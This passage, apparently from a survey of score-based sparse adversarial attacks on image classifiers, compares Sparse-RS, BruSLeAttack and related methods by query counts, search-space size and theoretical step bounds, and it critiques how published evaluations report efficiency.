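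PGD0 with estimated gradients shows the problem. On ResNet-50 with 150 pixels and a limit of 10,000 queries, it had an ASR of 59.4% and a mean of 4,263 queries. The calculation for successes alone is:

- failures contribute 0.406 × 10,000 = 4,060 queries to the mean;
- successes contribute the remaining 4,263 − 4,060 = 203;
- the mean over successes is 203 / 0.594, or about 342 queries.

Sparse-RS fooled the network on every image, with a mean of 359 queries. PGD0 failed on about 158 of the 389 images, but its mean over successes is 342 queries, so it would look more efficient by that measure. Rounding in the published ASR could change the 342 by about eight queries, less than the 17-query gap between the attacks.

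The table repeats the calculation for both pixel budgets.

| ResNet-50, untargeted | ASR | Mean, failures charged 10,000 | Mean over successes | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS, k = 50 | 94.6% | 1,176 | 672 | 150 |
| PGD0 with estimated gradients, k = 50 | 38.0% | 6,458 | 679 | 10,000 |
| Sparse-RS, k = 150 | 100% | 359 | 359 | 49 |
| PGD0 with estimated gradients, k = 150 | 59.4% | 4,263 | 342 | 240 |

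At 50 pixels, Sparse-RS fools two and a half times as many images as PGD0, but the mean number of queries over successes is almost the same for both attacks. This is because the averages cover different images. PGD0 succeeds mainly on easy images, while the average for Sparse-RS also includes hard images that took thousands of queries. A fair comparison would average only over the images that both attacks fooled, which requires the results for each image.

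Counting each failure as the full query limit also has a drawback, because the mean then depends on the limit. A failure at 10,000 queries shows only that the attack would have needed more than 10,000, so counting it as 10,000 gives a lower bound. If Croce and colleagues had set the limit at 100,000 for Sparse-RS at k = 50, and the extra queries had fooled no more images, the successes would still contribute 636 queries to the mean, but the failures would contribute 5,400 instead of 540. The mean would rise from 1,176 to about 6,000. Means calculated this way are comparable only between experiments with the same limit.

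### Why the median is so much lower

For Sparse-RS at k = 50, the median is 150 queries and the mean is 1,176. Most images need few queries, but a minority need thousands or never give way. The published figures are enough to split the mean into three parts:

- the fastest half of the images took at most 150 queries each, so they contribute at most 75;
- the failures, 5.4% of the images, contribute 540;
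- the slower successes, about 45% of the images, contribute the remaining 561 to 636, or roughly 1,260 to 1,430 queries each.

Nearly half of the mean query count comes from the 21 images on which the attack failed. The median would be the same if those images had taken 200 queries each, or if all the slower successes had been failures.

The median query count does not reflect how slow the slower half of the images are, so it can make unequal attacks look similar. On VGG with 150 pixels, it was 25 for Sparse-RS and 42 for PGD0 with estimated gradients, but PGD0 failed on 31.9% of the images and Sparse-RS on none. The median also jumps to the full query budget when the ASR falls below 50%. JSMA-CE, a score-based version of the saliency-map attack, had an ASR of 58.8% and a median of 2,460 queries on VGG at the same pixel budget. On ResNet-50 its ASR was 49.4%, so the median was the full 10,000.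 The mean is more stable and rose from 4,692 to 5,617.

Neither average shows what an attacker with a smaller budget could achieve. For an attacker limited to 500 queries, only the curve or a nearby checkpoint gives the ASR.

### Schedules that depend on the total budget

Even a full curve can be misleading if the attack's search schedule depends on the query limit. In each query, Sparse-RS replaces some of its k changed pixels and keeps the new set if the loss falls. It replaces many pixels at first to explore widely, then fewer to refine a nearly successful solution. Croce and colleagues set this schedule for 10,000 queries and rescale it for other limits. The table gives the schedule for their untargeted ImageNet attacks.

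| Share of the k pixels replaced per query | Starts at, in a run of 10,000 | Starts at, in a run of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0 | 0 |
| 7.5% | 50 | 5 |
| 6% | 200 | 20 |
| 5% | 500 | 50 |
| 3.75% | 1,000 | 100 |
| 3% | 2,000 | 200 |
| 2.5% | 4,000 | 400 |
| 2% | 6,000 | 600 |
| 1.5% | 8,000 | 800 |

With a budget of 200 pixels, the longer run still replaces ten pixels at a time at query 900, while the run planned for 1,000 queries replaces only three. The longer run's ASR after 1,000 queries is therefore not a measure of the ASR of an attack planned for 1,000 queries. It is probably lower, because the longer run has not yet begun its fine adjustments, but it could be higher if the shorter run settles too early on a poor set of pixels.

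The effect should be small at very low pixel budgets, because the attack always replaces a whole number of pixels and at least one. With 20 pixels, it replaces one at a time from query 20 in the shorter run and from query 200 in the longer one, so the two runs search in the same way after the first 200 queries.

Vo and colleagues' evaluation protocol explains how they chose images and target classes, but not whether their checkpoints come from one long run or from separate runs with different query limits. This makes no difference for BruSLeAttack, because the number of pixels it replaces depends on how many queries it has already made, not on the limit. Stopping a long run at 4,000 queries is therefore equivalent to planning a run of 4,000.

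Measuring Sparse-RS at early checkpoints of a single long run could put it at a disadvantage. In the targeted ImageNet experiments with 500 pixels, BruSLeAttack's lead on ResNet-50 shrank from 19.3 points at 4,000 queries to 3.4 at 10,000. If Vo and colleagues used the published ImageNet settings in a single run of 10,000 queries, Sparse-RS was still replacing five pixels at a time shortly before query 4,000, whereas in a run planned for 4,000 it would have been down to two or three. The lead could have narrowed because of this unfinished schedule, because BruSLeAttack is faster, or both. The comparison at the final checkpoint avoids the problem because both attacks have then completed their planned searches.

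### Uncounted queries, restarts and early stopping

Researchers don't always count every query an attack makes. After every ten gradient-estimation queries, JSMA-CE changes the k most promising pixels and checks the label. Croce and colleagues don't count these checks, so with a limit of 10,000 queries, JSMA-CE gets up to 1,000 extra. This gives it an advantage over their own attack, but it still fooled ResNet-50 on only 29.0% of images at k = 50.

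BruSLeAttack begins by testing ten random sets of pixels and keeping the best. In the pseudocode of Vo and colleagues, the query counter starts at 1 after these ten tests, so a limit of T allows T + 9 queries. The pseudocode for Sparse-RS also leaves one initial query uncounted, which reduces BruSLeAttack's advantage to eight. Eight queries hardly matter on ImageNet, where the limit is at least 5,000, but they are 8% of the 100 queries at the first CIFAR-10 checkpoint. At that checkpoint, with 10 pixels, BruSLeAttack had an ASR of 42.3%, compared with 36.2% for Sparse-RS. Judging by how quickly BruSLeAttack's ASR was rising, eight queries would add roughly 1 to 3.5 points, so they could explain part of the 6.1-point lead but not all of it. This assumes that the code counts queries the way the pseudocode does.

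Query counts should also include the queries used to prepare an attack. Before combining pixels, CornerSearch tests eight extreme colours at each one, which takes 8 × 50,176 = 401,408 queries on an ImageNet photograph. With Croce and colleagues' settings, the untargeted search that follows takes another 200,000. Reporting only the second stage would leave out two thirds of the queries.

Restarts multiply the budget in a similar way. If an attack runs five times with 10,000 queries each, and an image counts as fooled when any run succeeds, the limit is 50,000 queries. Croce and colleagues count queries this way when they compare five runs of Sparse-RS with one run of CornerSearch at 50,000 queries on two MNIST classifiers.

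The benefit of spending queries on restarts depends on the attack. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* tests this on CIFAR-10 with an earlier version of GRS. Two runs of 10,000 steps left fewer images unbroken than one run of 23,000 steps in 9 of 13 configurations, despite taking fewer steps in total. The gains were small, between 0.1 and 1.4 points. On the standard network with 5 pixels, one run of 10,000 steps left 5.8% of images unbroken and two runs left 4.6%. If chance alone decided which images survived, two runs would have left about 0.3%, so most of the survivors are images that are consistently hard for the attack to break.

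Stopping at the first success saves queries without changing the ASR, and Sparse-RS, BruSLeAttack and GRS all do it. Giving up early on images that seem unlikely to succeed also lowers the mean query count, but it can also reduce the ASR. TPA, which uses reinforcement learning to place an adversarial patch, has a stopping rule that can end an attack before the query limit. Croce and colleagues allowed it 50,000 queries per image for targeted 40×40 patches on VGG. It succeeded on 5.1% of images with a mean of 29,934 queries, while LOAP, another patch attack, succeeded on 23.9% with a mean of 44,134. TPA has the lower mean only because its failures ended early. If each failure had used all 50,000 queries, its mean would have been at least 47,450.

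### Counting the work of gradient attacks

White-box attacks have no query count, so *RLGPA* uses them as references only for the success rate at a given sparsity. Comparing their efficiency with that of score-based attacks requires a measure of computation.

A forward pass calculates the scores for one image, so a query requires one forward pass. A backward pass calculates the gradient, and *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts it as two forward passes. Each iteration of sPGD or GRS uses one pass of each kind and therefore costs three units, compared with one unit for a query of Sparse-RS. For attacks of 10,000 steps, the costs per image are:

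- Sparse-RS: 10,000 forward passes;
- sPGD or GRS: 30,000;
- sparse-AutoAttack: up to 70,000, for two versions of sPGD followed by Sparse-RS.

The ensemble stops attacking an image once one of its attacks succeeds, so it reaches the maximum only on images that survive the first two attacks and nearly all of the third.

A graph with iterations on the horizontal axis therefore favours gradient attacks. For equal computation, Sparse-RS at 10,000 queries should be compared with gradient attacks at about 3,333 iterations. On the standard ResNet-50 with a 50-pixel budget, the stronger version of sPGD failed on 3.7% of images after 10,000 iterations and Sparse-RS failed on 5.3% after 10,000 queries, but sPGD could use up to three times as much computation.

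The number of forward passes doesn't reliably predict running time either. On one CIFAR-10 network, sPGD took 138 seconds for 1,000 images and Sparse-RS took 423, although each Sparse-RS step takes a third as much computation. The gap may come partly from how quickly each attack finishes with the easy images and partly from the code. Small images pass through a network so fast that the bookkeeping between queries can take up much of the running time. Hardware and batch size also affect running time, so *STROKE* compares times only after rerunning the attacks with the same hardware, batching and query counting.

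## Why higher resolution enlarges the search

The number of ways to choose the k pixels of a sparse attack from the N in an image is

C(N, k) = N! / (k! (N − k)!).

CornerSearch and Sparse-RS colour pixels using only the eight corners of the colour cube, where red, green and blue are each 0 or 1. There are 8ᵏ ways to colour k pixels, so the attack has C(N, k) × 8ᵏ candidate images. The table gives the numbers for k = 10.

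| Dataset | Pixels (N) | Sets of 10 pixels | Candidates with eight colours per pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 3.6 × 10³² |
| STL-10 | 9,216 | 1.2 × 10³³ | 1.3 × 10⁴² |
| ImageNet | 50,176 | 2.8 × 10⁴⁰ | 3.0 × 10⁴⁹ |

Using only the corners of the colour cube would not weaken the attack if the margin depended linearly on each colour value, because a linear function on an interval is always lowest at one of the ends. Real networks are not linear, but extreme colours still seem to work better than moderate ones. In targeted attacks on CIFAR-10 with 10 pixels and 500 queries, Vo and colleagues achieved a success rate of 68.2% with random corner colours and 55.5% with random colours from the whole cube.

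The number of possible pixel sets grows much faster with resolution if the attacker can change a fixed share of the image rather than a fixed number of pixels. With k fixed at 10, going from CIFAR-10 to ImageNet multiplies the number of sets by about 8 × 10¹⁶. At 1% of the pixels, k is 10 on CIFAR-10, 92 on STL-10 and about 500 on ImageNet, and the number of sets goes from about 10²³·⁵ to 10²²² to 10¹²¹⁵, so the exponent grows about fiftyfold. Allowing eight colours per pixel multiplies the ImageNet count by about another 10⁴⁵².

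Trying every candidate is practical only for tiny pixel budgets. At a thousand queries a second, testing all pairs of pixels in all their colours would take about nine hours on a CIFAR-10 image and two and a half years on an ImageNet photograph. Testing all sets of three pixels would take nearly three years even on the CIFAR-10 image.

### What NP-hardness does and does not imply

*SparseFool* (2018), which introduces a white-box attack, notes that minimising the number of changed pixels leads to NP-hard problems, for which no method can guarantee the true minimum in general. Vo and colleagues give the same reason for the difficulty of score-based sparse attacks. Most computer scientists doubt that any efficient method can solve every instance of an NP-hard problem, where "efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Such a method would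 also give efficient methods for thousands of scheduling, routing and packing problems.

NP-hardness describes the worst case, so the problem could still be easy for most photographs and most trained networks. It also applies to finding the exact minimum number of pixels needed to change the label, while an attacker with a budget of 50 pixels can use any set of 50 that changes it, and there may be an enormous number of such sets.

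NP-hardness also does not explain why ImageNet should be harder than CIFAR-10. If k stays at 10, the number of candidates grows roughly as N¹⁰. This is polynomial in N, so exhaustive search technically counts as efficient, even though it would have to go through 3 × 10⁴⁹ candidates. In addition, NP-hardness concerns computing time rather than queries, and a score-based attacker usually runs out of queries first.

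The search is hard because pixels interact inside a network. Croce and colleagues point out that for a linear classifier with known weights and on/off inputs, an attacker can find the exact solution by calculating how much flipping each input would lower the margin, then flipping the k best. The effect of each flip doesn't depend on the others, so there is no need to compare combinations.

SparseFool takes advantage of this by repeatedly replacing the network with a linear approximation. It also minimises the sum of the absolute changes instead of the number of changed values. This turns the search into a convex problem that standard methods can solve, but the solutions are far from the best available. With a budget of 50 colour channels on ResNet-50, Croce and colleagues measured a robust error of 42.0% for SparseFool, compared with 88.8% for Sparse-RS and about 22% without any attack. However,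 SparseFool was not designed for this task, since its objective is not the number of changed channels.

### The cost of testing every pixel

An attacker who can't see the weights could start by testing each pixel separately. CornerSearch does this with all eight corner colours, which takes 8N queries for an image with N pixels. That is 8,192 queries on CIFAR-10, 73,728 on STL-10 and 401,408 on ImageNet.

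This number of queries grows in proportion to N, far more slowly than the number of pixel sets. But on ImageNet it already reaches 40 times the usual limit of 10,000 queries before the main phase of the attack begins.

The scan ranks all the one-pixel changes by how far each moves the scores towards an error. The main phase combines changes from the top of this ranking. From a list of n changes, CornerSearch draws the i-th with probability (2n − 2i + 1)/n². Croce and colleagues used a list of 500 for untargeted attacks on ImageNet, so the first change was 999 times as likely to be drawn as the last. Choosing ten changes from 500 leaves at most 2.5 × 10²⁰ combinations, compared with 3 × 10⁴⁹ before the scan.

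Even so, the scan does not guarantee a good attack. With 150 pixels and about 450,000 queries, CornerSearch reached the target class for only 2% of 100 ImageNet images on ResNet-50, while Sparse-RS reached it for 95.6% with at most 100,000 queries. Croce and colleagues note that CornerSearch was designed mainly for untargeted attacks.

Another likely reason is that CornerSearch never updates its ranking. It measures each change on the unaltered image and tries each combination independently of earlier ones. Croce and Hein chose this design so that the attack could not get stuck after a bad early choice and could test many images in parallel, but it also prevents the attack from refining a combination that almost works.

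### Why the count does not settle the difficulty

Increasing the budget from 50 to 150 pixels on ImageNet raises the number of possible pixel sets from about 3 × 10¹⁷⁰ to 2 × 10⁴⁴², but the median number of queries Sparse-RS needed on ResNet-50 fell to about a third. The larger budget makes the search easier because a larger share of the candidates fool the network.

Reducing the number of candidates doesn't necessarily help either. BruSLeAttack gives each pixel one random colour in advance, which divides the number of candidates by 8ᵏ, or about 10¹⁸¹ for 200 pixels. Vo and colleagues tried the same restriction on Sparse-RS in targeted attacks on ImageNet with 200 pixels. The success rate was 49.2% with the restriction and 49.9% without it after 4,000 queries, and 79.3% with it and 79.1% without it after 10,000. We would expect such similar rates if fixing colours at random removes good and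 bad choices in about equal proportion.

An attack that improves its solution step by step needs a reasonable chance that the next change will help. Two mathematical results, one for linear models and one for a slightly more general kind of model, show how this chance depends on N.

### Finding k of the m most useful inputs

Croce and colleagues analyse Sparse-RS on a linear classifier with N on/off inputs and unknown weights. The attacker wants to flip the k inputs that lower the margin most. Measuring every weight would take about N queries, but an attack rarely needs the best k. The researchers therefore study how many queries it takes to find any k of the m most useful inputs.

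In this simplified version of Sparse-RS, each query swaps one randomly chosen input out of the current set and a random new one in. The attack keeps the swap if the margin falls. Suppose i of the k inputs in the set are already among the m most useful. To raise i by one, the swap must remove one of the other k − i and bring in one of the m − i useful inputs that are still outside. The probability of this is

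(k − i)/k × (m − i)/(N − k).

The number i never falls, because replacing one of the m most useful inputs with a less useful one raises the margin, and the attack rejects the swap. The average wait for each improvement is one divided by its probability. If the search starts with none of the m most useful inputs, adding up the waits gives Proposition 4.1 of the paper:

expected queries = k(N − k) × Σ 1/((k − i)(m − i)), where the sum runs over i = 0, 1, …, k − 1.

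The table shows this for k = 10, with each pixel counted as one input. In the third column, 50 inputs count as useful at every image size. In the last column, 4.9% of the N inputs count as useful, so their number grows with the image.

| Dataset | N | Expected queries, m = 50 | Expected queries, m = 4.9% of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 690 | 690 (m = 50) |
| STL-10 | 9,216 | 6,200 | 610 (m = 450) |
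| ImageNet | 50,176 | 34,000 | 600 (m = 2,450) |

If the number of useful pixels stays at 50, the ImageNet search takes about fifty times as long as the CIFAR-10 search. If it grows with the image, the ImageNet search is slightly faster, because finding a few useful pixels hardly depletes a supply of 2,450. When m is much larger than k, the formula is approximately

(N/m) × k × (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k).

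So the share of useful pixels, m/N, matters far more than N itself.

Each useful pixel takes longer to find than the last. With N = 1,024 and m = 50, the first takes about 20 queries and the tenth takes about 247. By then only one pixel in the set still needs replacing, so nine out of ten swaps remove a useful pixel.

Croce and colleagues conclude that the expected number of queries grows more slowly than N if m is large enough, but this requires m to grow with N. For a fixed m, the formula is still roughly proportional to N. If only the ten best pixels will do (m = k = 10), random swapping takes about 780,000 queries on an ImageNet-sized input, while measuring all the weights one at a time would take about 50,000. Random search is a poor way to find the exact optimum, but it is very efficient when thousands of pixels are good enough.

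### When only some of the pixels need to help

Proposition 4.1 requires all k pixels to be useful, which is too strict for large budgets because an attacker who may change 200 pixels might need only ten good ones. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* analyses a model in which h of the N pixels are helpful. Each helpful pixel in the attack's set of k lowers the margin by the same amount, provided it has its best colour, and the other pixels have no effect. The attack succeeds once its set contains r helpful pixels.

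As before, the attack swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps only improvements. If it starts with none of the helpful pixels, Proposition 2 of the paper gives

expected steps = Σ k(N − k)/((k − j)(h − j)), where the sum runs over j = 0, 1, …, r − 1.

When r = k, this is Proposition 4.1 with h in place of m. In the paper's example, which is the size of a CIFAR-10 image (N = 1,024, h = 50, k = 20, r = 10), the result is about 300 steps. For an ImageNet image with the same share of helpful pixels (h = 2,450), it is about 275 steps. If there were still only 50 helpful pixels, it would be about 15,000.

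The next table varies the budget and keeps N = 50,176, h = 2,450 and r = 10. A real attack starts from a random set of pixels, which contains some helpful ones by chance, so the last column repeats the calculation starting from the average number of helpful pixels in such a set, rounded to a whole pixel.

| Pixel budget (k) | Expected steps, starting with none | Helpful pixels in an average random set | Expected steps from that start |
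|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 0.5 | 600 |
| 20 | 275 | 1.0 | 254 |
| 50 | 226 | 2.4 | 185 |
| 100 | 215 | 4.9 | 110 |
| 200 | 210 | 9.8 | 0 |

An attacker can therefore save queries by changing more pixels, but the savings get smaller. If the search starts with no helpful pixels, raising the pixel budget k from 10 to 20 saves about 325 steps, while raising it from 20 to 200 saves only 65 more. At k = 10, every pixel has to be helpful, so most of the steps go to finding the last few. At k = 20, ten pixels are spare, so a random swap is much less likely to remove a helpful one. Above k = 20, most of the steps go to finding helpful pixels outside the set, and a larger budget hardly speeds this up as long as the attack draws one pixel at a time.

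The limit of about 200 steps no longer applies when the search starts from a random set of pixels. A random set of 200 pixels contains 9.8 helpful ones on average, so about half of these sets would succeed without any search. Each extra pixel still saves fewer steps as k grows, from about 35 between k = 10 and k = 20 to about one between k = 100 and k = 200.

Measured query counts follow a similar pattern. Croce and colleagues ran Sparse-RS on ResNet-50 ten times at each of three pixel budgets. The median query count, averaged over the ten runs, was 166 with 50 pixels, 74 with 100 and 49 with 150. The first 50 extra pixels therefore lowered the median by 92 queries, and the next 50 lowered it by 25. On VGG, the corresponding medians were 86, 43 and 26.

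These medians can't be matched to the table row by row, because nobody knows r and h for a real photograph and both must vary from image to image. Sparse-RS also replaces up to 15% of its pixels at once early in the search, which the single-swap formula leaves out.

The search also takes much longer when an image requires more helpful pixels. With k = 50 and the same 2,450 helpful pixels, a search that starts with none of them takes about 226 steps if ten of the 50 chosen pixels must be helpful, 520 if twenty must be, and 4,700 if all fifty must be. This may explain why Sparse-RS fools the classifier on most images within a few hundred queries but needs thousands for others. Higher resolution could also make attacks harder in this way, even if the share of helpful pixels stays the same. A pixel covers 1/49 as much of the picture at 224×224 as at 32×32, so each one may affect the scores less,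 and the attack may need more of them.

### Keeping only improvements

The low step counts depend on the attack keeping every gain it makes. The same paper compares this with an attack that accepts every step and has no useful information about which pixels are helpful. Each set it tries is then effectively a random draw, and the probability that the set contains at least r helpful pixels is at most

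C(k, r) × (h/N)ʳ.

With N = 1,024, h = 50, k = 20 and r = 10, the formula gives 184,756 × (50/1024)¹⁰, or about 1.4 × 10⁻⁸. The attack would need roughly 7 × 10⁷ steps for one success, compared with about 300 for the attack that keeps only improvements. The actual gap is larger because the formula overstates the chance of success.

A random set of 20 pixels contains one helpful pixel on average, so finding ten at once is extremely unlikely. An attack that rejects bad swaps can collect them one by one, and even the tenth takes only about 45 steps. The formula depends only on the share h/N, so the figure of 7 × 10⁷ is the same for an ImageNet image with 2,450 helpful pixels.

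Real gradient attacks have some information about which pixels to change, so accepting every step weakens them much less than this. In one experiment on the standard ImageNet ResNet-50 with a 50-pixel budget, GRS reduced robust accuracy to 3.3%, while a version that accepted every candidate reduced it only to 27.3%.

### How far real networks depart from the models

Proposition 4.1 assumes a linear classifier. Croce and colleagues argue that it should also hold approximately for neural networks when the perturbed image stays close to the original, because most modern networks are piecewise linear. But a full-sized pixel change can move the image too far from the original for this argument to apply.

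*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* checks the linear approximation by stopping searches partway through and testing individual changes. On the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, the change in margin predicted from the gradient had a correlation of −0.21 with the actual change from adding a pixel, so the approximation tended to rank full-sized changes in the wrong order.

Proposition 2 requires the effects of separate pixel changes to add up, but it doesn't require an accurate gradient. For single swaps, the effects nearly do add up. The paper measured the effect of adding one pixel, removing another, and doing both. The correlation between the sum of the separate effects and the combined effect was 0.99 on the same ResNet-50 and between 0.95 and 1.00 on all 17 networks tested. These measurements cover only one swap at a time, and a pixel that helped at the start may no longer help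 after dozens of swaps.

In the additive model, a search that keeps only improvements also always succeeds eventually, as long as the image has enough helpful pixels and the budget is large enough. In a real network, the same search can get stuck on a set of pixels that no single swap improves, even though a completely different set would fool the classifier.

The model also assumes that each new pixel gets its best colour, whereas Sparse-RS picks one of the eight corners at random. If only one corner worked at each helpful pixel, every expected step count would be eight times as high, so 600 steps would become 4,800. If several corners work, the increase is smaller.

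Neither proposition predicts how the share of helpful pixels changes with resolution. In the same tests, an estimated 5.2% of random swaps lowered the margin on the standard ImageNet ResNet-50, compared with 0.2% on the standard CIFAR-10 network. These figures are only a rough indication of that share, because the ImageNet searches used 50 pixels and the CIFAR-10 searches probably used far fewer. In a small set, most pixels may already be helpful, so a random swap is likely to remove a helpful one even if there are many more outside the set.

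## How attacks choose pixels within a query limit

Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack both start with a random set of k changed pixels and improve it by swapping pixels in and out. Sparse-RS picks every swap at random, while BruSLeAttack uses the results of earlier swaps to choose the next one. An attacker who sees only labels has no score to improve, so label-only attacks start from an image that already gets the wrong label and restore as much of the original as they can.

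### Sparse-RS

Sparse-RS is a form of random search, an optimisation method from the 1960s that proposes a random change to the current solution and keeps it only if the result improves. The loss is the number the attack tries to lower. Croce and colleagues apply the method to pixels as follows:

1. Pick k pixels at random, give each a random corner of the colour cube, submit the image and record the loss.
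2. Restore some of the k pixels to their original colours, and give random corner colours to the same number of pixels from the rest of the image.
3. Submit the new image. If its loss is lower than the recorded one, keep the new set and record its loss. Otherwise go back to the old set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the attack succeeds or the queries run out.

A pixel that stays in the set keeps its colour. To recolour it, the attack has to drop it in one successful swap and happen to draw it again later. At one swap per query, the chance of drawing a particular ImageNet pixel within 10,000 queries is about 18%, so the attack tries only one colour for most of the pixels it draws.

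The share of pixels replaced in step 2 shrinks during the attack, from 15% to 1.5% in untargeted attacks on ImageNet and from 5% to 0.5% in targeted ones. With 150 pixels and 100,000 queries, a targeted attack at first replaces seven or eight pixels at a time, but only one from query 40,000 on.

Large swaps rarely work once the set contains many useful pixels. If 30 of 50 chosen pixels are useful, swapping one at random removes a useless pixel 40% of the time, but swapping eight removes only useless pixels about once in 4,300 tries. A large swap can still succeed if the new pixels make up for the useful ones it removes, but this becomes less likely as the set improves.

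The loss depends on the goal. For untargeted attacks it is the margin. For targeted attacks it is the cross-entropy of the target class t,

L = −log p_t,

where p_t is the probability the network gives to that class. Raising p_t from 0.1% to 0.2% lowers this loss by 0.69, as much as raising it from 40% to 80%. The attack can therefore measure progress even when the target class is far behind.

However, a lower cross-entropy doesn't always bring the target class closer to becoming the top prediction. If the leading class rises from 50% to 60% and the target from 10% to 12% as other classes become less probable, the loss falls, but the leading class is still five times as probable as the target.

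### A worked example

This example uses a grey image of 4×4 pixels, numbered 1 to 16, with a margin of 2.0 and a budget of four pixels. To keep the arithmetic simple, each colour change raises or lowers the margin by a fixed amount, shown in brackets. The attacker sees only the total margin. Each swap replaces a half or a quarter of the chosen pixels, far more than in a real attack.

| Query | Pixels restored | Pixels changed | Margin | Result |
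|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 3 red (−0.5), 6 white (0), 11 blue (+0.1), 14 black (−0.2) | 1.4 | starting set |
| 2 | 6 and 14 | 2 green (+0.2), 9 yellow (−0.1) | 1.7 | rejected |
| 3 | 6 and 11 | 8 magenta (−0.9), 9 cyan (+0.2) | 0.6 | kept |
| 4 | 9 | 5 black (−0.7) | −0.3 | kept, wrong label |

At query 2, the attack rejects a yellow pixel 9 that would have lowered the margin on its own, because the attack tests it together with a harmful green pixel. At query 3, the attack keeps a harmful cyan pixel 9 because the magenta pixel more than offsets it. Swapping one pixel at a time would avoid these mistakes but test fewer pixels per query.

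Sparse-RS also doesn't use rejected swaps to choose later ones. After query 2, it is as likely to try restoring pixels 6 and 14 again as any other pair.

### Fixed colours in BruSLeAttack

BruSLeAttack starts by generating one random image x′ of the same size as the original, in which every pixel has a random corner colour. The attack never alters this image. It searches only for a mask u, a grid with a 1 at each of the k pixels to change and a 0 everywhere else. The altered image is

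x̃ = u·x′ + (1 − u)·x,

so it takes the colour of x′ where the mask is 1 and keeps the original colour where the mask is 0.

Vo and colleagues say that this makes the search space eight times smaller than that of Sparse-RS. Their appendix reasons that each pixel has eight possible corner colours in Sparse-RS and only one here. The factor of eight applies to the number of ways to change a single pixel, which drops from 401,408 to 50,176 on an ImageNet photograph. The number of complete candidate images with k changed pixels falls by a factor of 8ᵏ. The same appendix gives the size of the reduced space as C(N, k), which counts complete sets of k pixels rather than single-pixel changes.

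This restriction means the attack can't benefit from a pixel that would help only in red if x′ makes it green. But letting the attack choose among more colours lowered its success rate on CIFAR-10. With 10 pixels and 500 queries, the targeted success rate was 68.2% with one colour per pixel, 60.1% with a choice of two and 57.9% with a choice of four. The extra choices probably take more queries to explore than such a small budget allows.

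Vo and colleagues tried other sources of colour in the same setting. Taking the colours from a real photograph gave a success rate of 62.7%. Choosing random colours that tend to differ from the original image gave 70.2%, slightly better than the standard method. With 40 pixels, though, random colours did slightly worse (97.9% compared with 98.5%).

Repeating the 10-pixel experiment with ten random seeds gave success rates between 68.1% and 68.7%. Each rate is an average over 9,000 attacks, so good and bad luck with the colours would largely cancel out. The narrow range therefore doesn't rule out that many of the failed attacks would succeed with a new colour image.

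### Learning from past swaps

BruSLeAttack keeps two counts for each pixel. The count n goes up by one with every query in which the pixel belongs to the current set, the proposed set or both. The count a goes up by one whenever the attack tries to remove the pixel and the loss doesn't fall. The pixel's weight is

w = (a + 0.01) / (n + 0.01).

A high weight means that attempts to remove the pixel have often failed, which suggests that it matters to the attack. In each query, the attack randomly selects which pixels in the current set to keep, with probability proportional to their weights. It selects new pixels from outside the set in a similar way.

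Query 2 of the worked example shows what this does. Suppose BruSLeAttack makes the same swap from the same starting set, whose four pixels begin with n = 1 and a = 0. After the rejection, the weights are:

- pixels 6 and 14, which the attack tried to remove: 1.01/2.01 = 0.50;
- pixels 3 and 11, which stayed in the set: 0.01/2.01 = 0.005;
- pixels 2 and 9, which the attack tried to add: 0.01/1.01 = 0.01;
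- the ten pixels it has not touched: 1.

The next query will almost certainly keep pixels 6 and 14 and try replacing 3 and 11 with pixels from the ten untouched ones. At this stage the weights are a poor guide to importance, since pixel 3 is the most useful in the set and pixel 6 does nothing. They mainly make the attack test each pixel in turn. The weight of a pixel that stays in the set falls with every query unless another attempt to remove it fails, so the attack eventually tests it again.

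The rule also penalizes every pixel in a bad swap, including any that helped. Pixel 9 was helpful in yellow, but it is now about a hundred times less likely to enter the set than an untouched pixel. That would be a serious loss in a 16-pixel image, but it matters less on ImageNet, where the attack has around 50,000 other pixels to try.

Vo and colleagues derive the weights from a Dirichlet–categorical model. A categorical distribution gives each pixel a fixed chance of being drawn, and a Dirichlet distribution describes uncertainty about those chances with one parameter per pixel. The attack uses only the average chances, each of which is a pixel's parameter divided by the sum of all the parameters, so the weights above are the parameters themselves. In the textbook model, each observation of a pixel adds one to its parameter. BruSLeAttack instead uses the ratio of two counts, so it is closer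 to a heuristic than to an exact Bayesian calculation.

Anyone implementing the attack should follow the paper's pseudocode, because two of its formulas seem to contain errors. One equation raises a for the pixels that a failed swap tried to add, while the text and pseudocode raise it for those the swap tried to remove. The other problem, which also affects the pseudocode, is the share of pixels replaced at query t. The paper describes a share that shrinks over time but gives the formula as

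λ₀(t^0.24 + 0.997^t).

This grows with t, and in the untargeted setting (λ₀ = 0.3) it passes 100% within about 50 queries. The exponent was probably meant to be −0.24. With that exponent, the share in a targeted ImageNet attack (λ₀ = 0.05) would fall from 10% to about 0.5% over 10,000 queries.

### Favouring large colour changes

When BruSLeAttack draws new pixels, it multiplies each pixel's weight by the difference between the pixel's original colour and its fixed colour, averaged over the three channels. A light grey pixel with all channels at 0.8 has a difference of 0.8 if its fixed colour is black and 0.2 if it is white, so it is four times as likely to enter the set with black as with white, other things being equal. A pixel whose fixed colour matches the original has a difference of zero, so the attack never draws it as a new pixel, although the random starting set may contain a few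 of these.

The table gives targeted success rates on 500 pairs of an ImageNet image and a target class, with and without this map of differences.

| Pixels | Queries | Sparse-RS | BruSLeAttack without the map | BruSLeAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2,000 | 9.4% | 8.8% | 12.0% |
| 100 | 10,000 | 38.4% | 38.2% | 40.4% |
| 200 | 2,000 | 23.6% | 30.2% | 33.2% |
| 200 | 10,000 | 78.8% | 78.6% | 82.4% |
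| 300 | 2,000 | 29.6% | 43.6% | 45.4% |
| 300 | 10,000 | 92.0% | 94.6% | 94.6% |

With 100 pixels, BruSLeAttack without the map is no better than Sparse-RS, so the full attack's small lead comes entirely from the map, which favours large colour changes. With 300 pixels, most of the lead remains without the map, and at 10,000 queries the map makes no difference. Some of these gaps could be chance. For example, the lead at 100 pixels and 10,000 queries is ten attacks out of 500.

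### Which idea makes the difference

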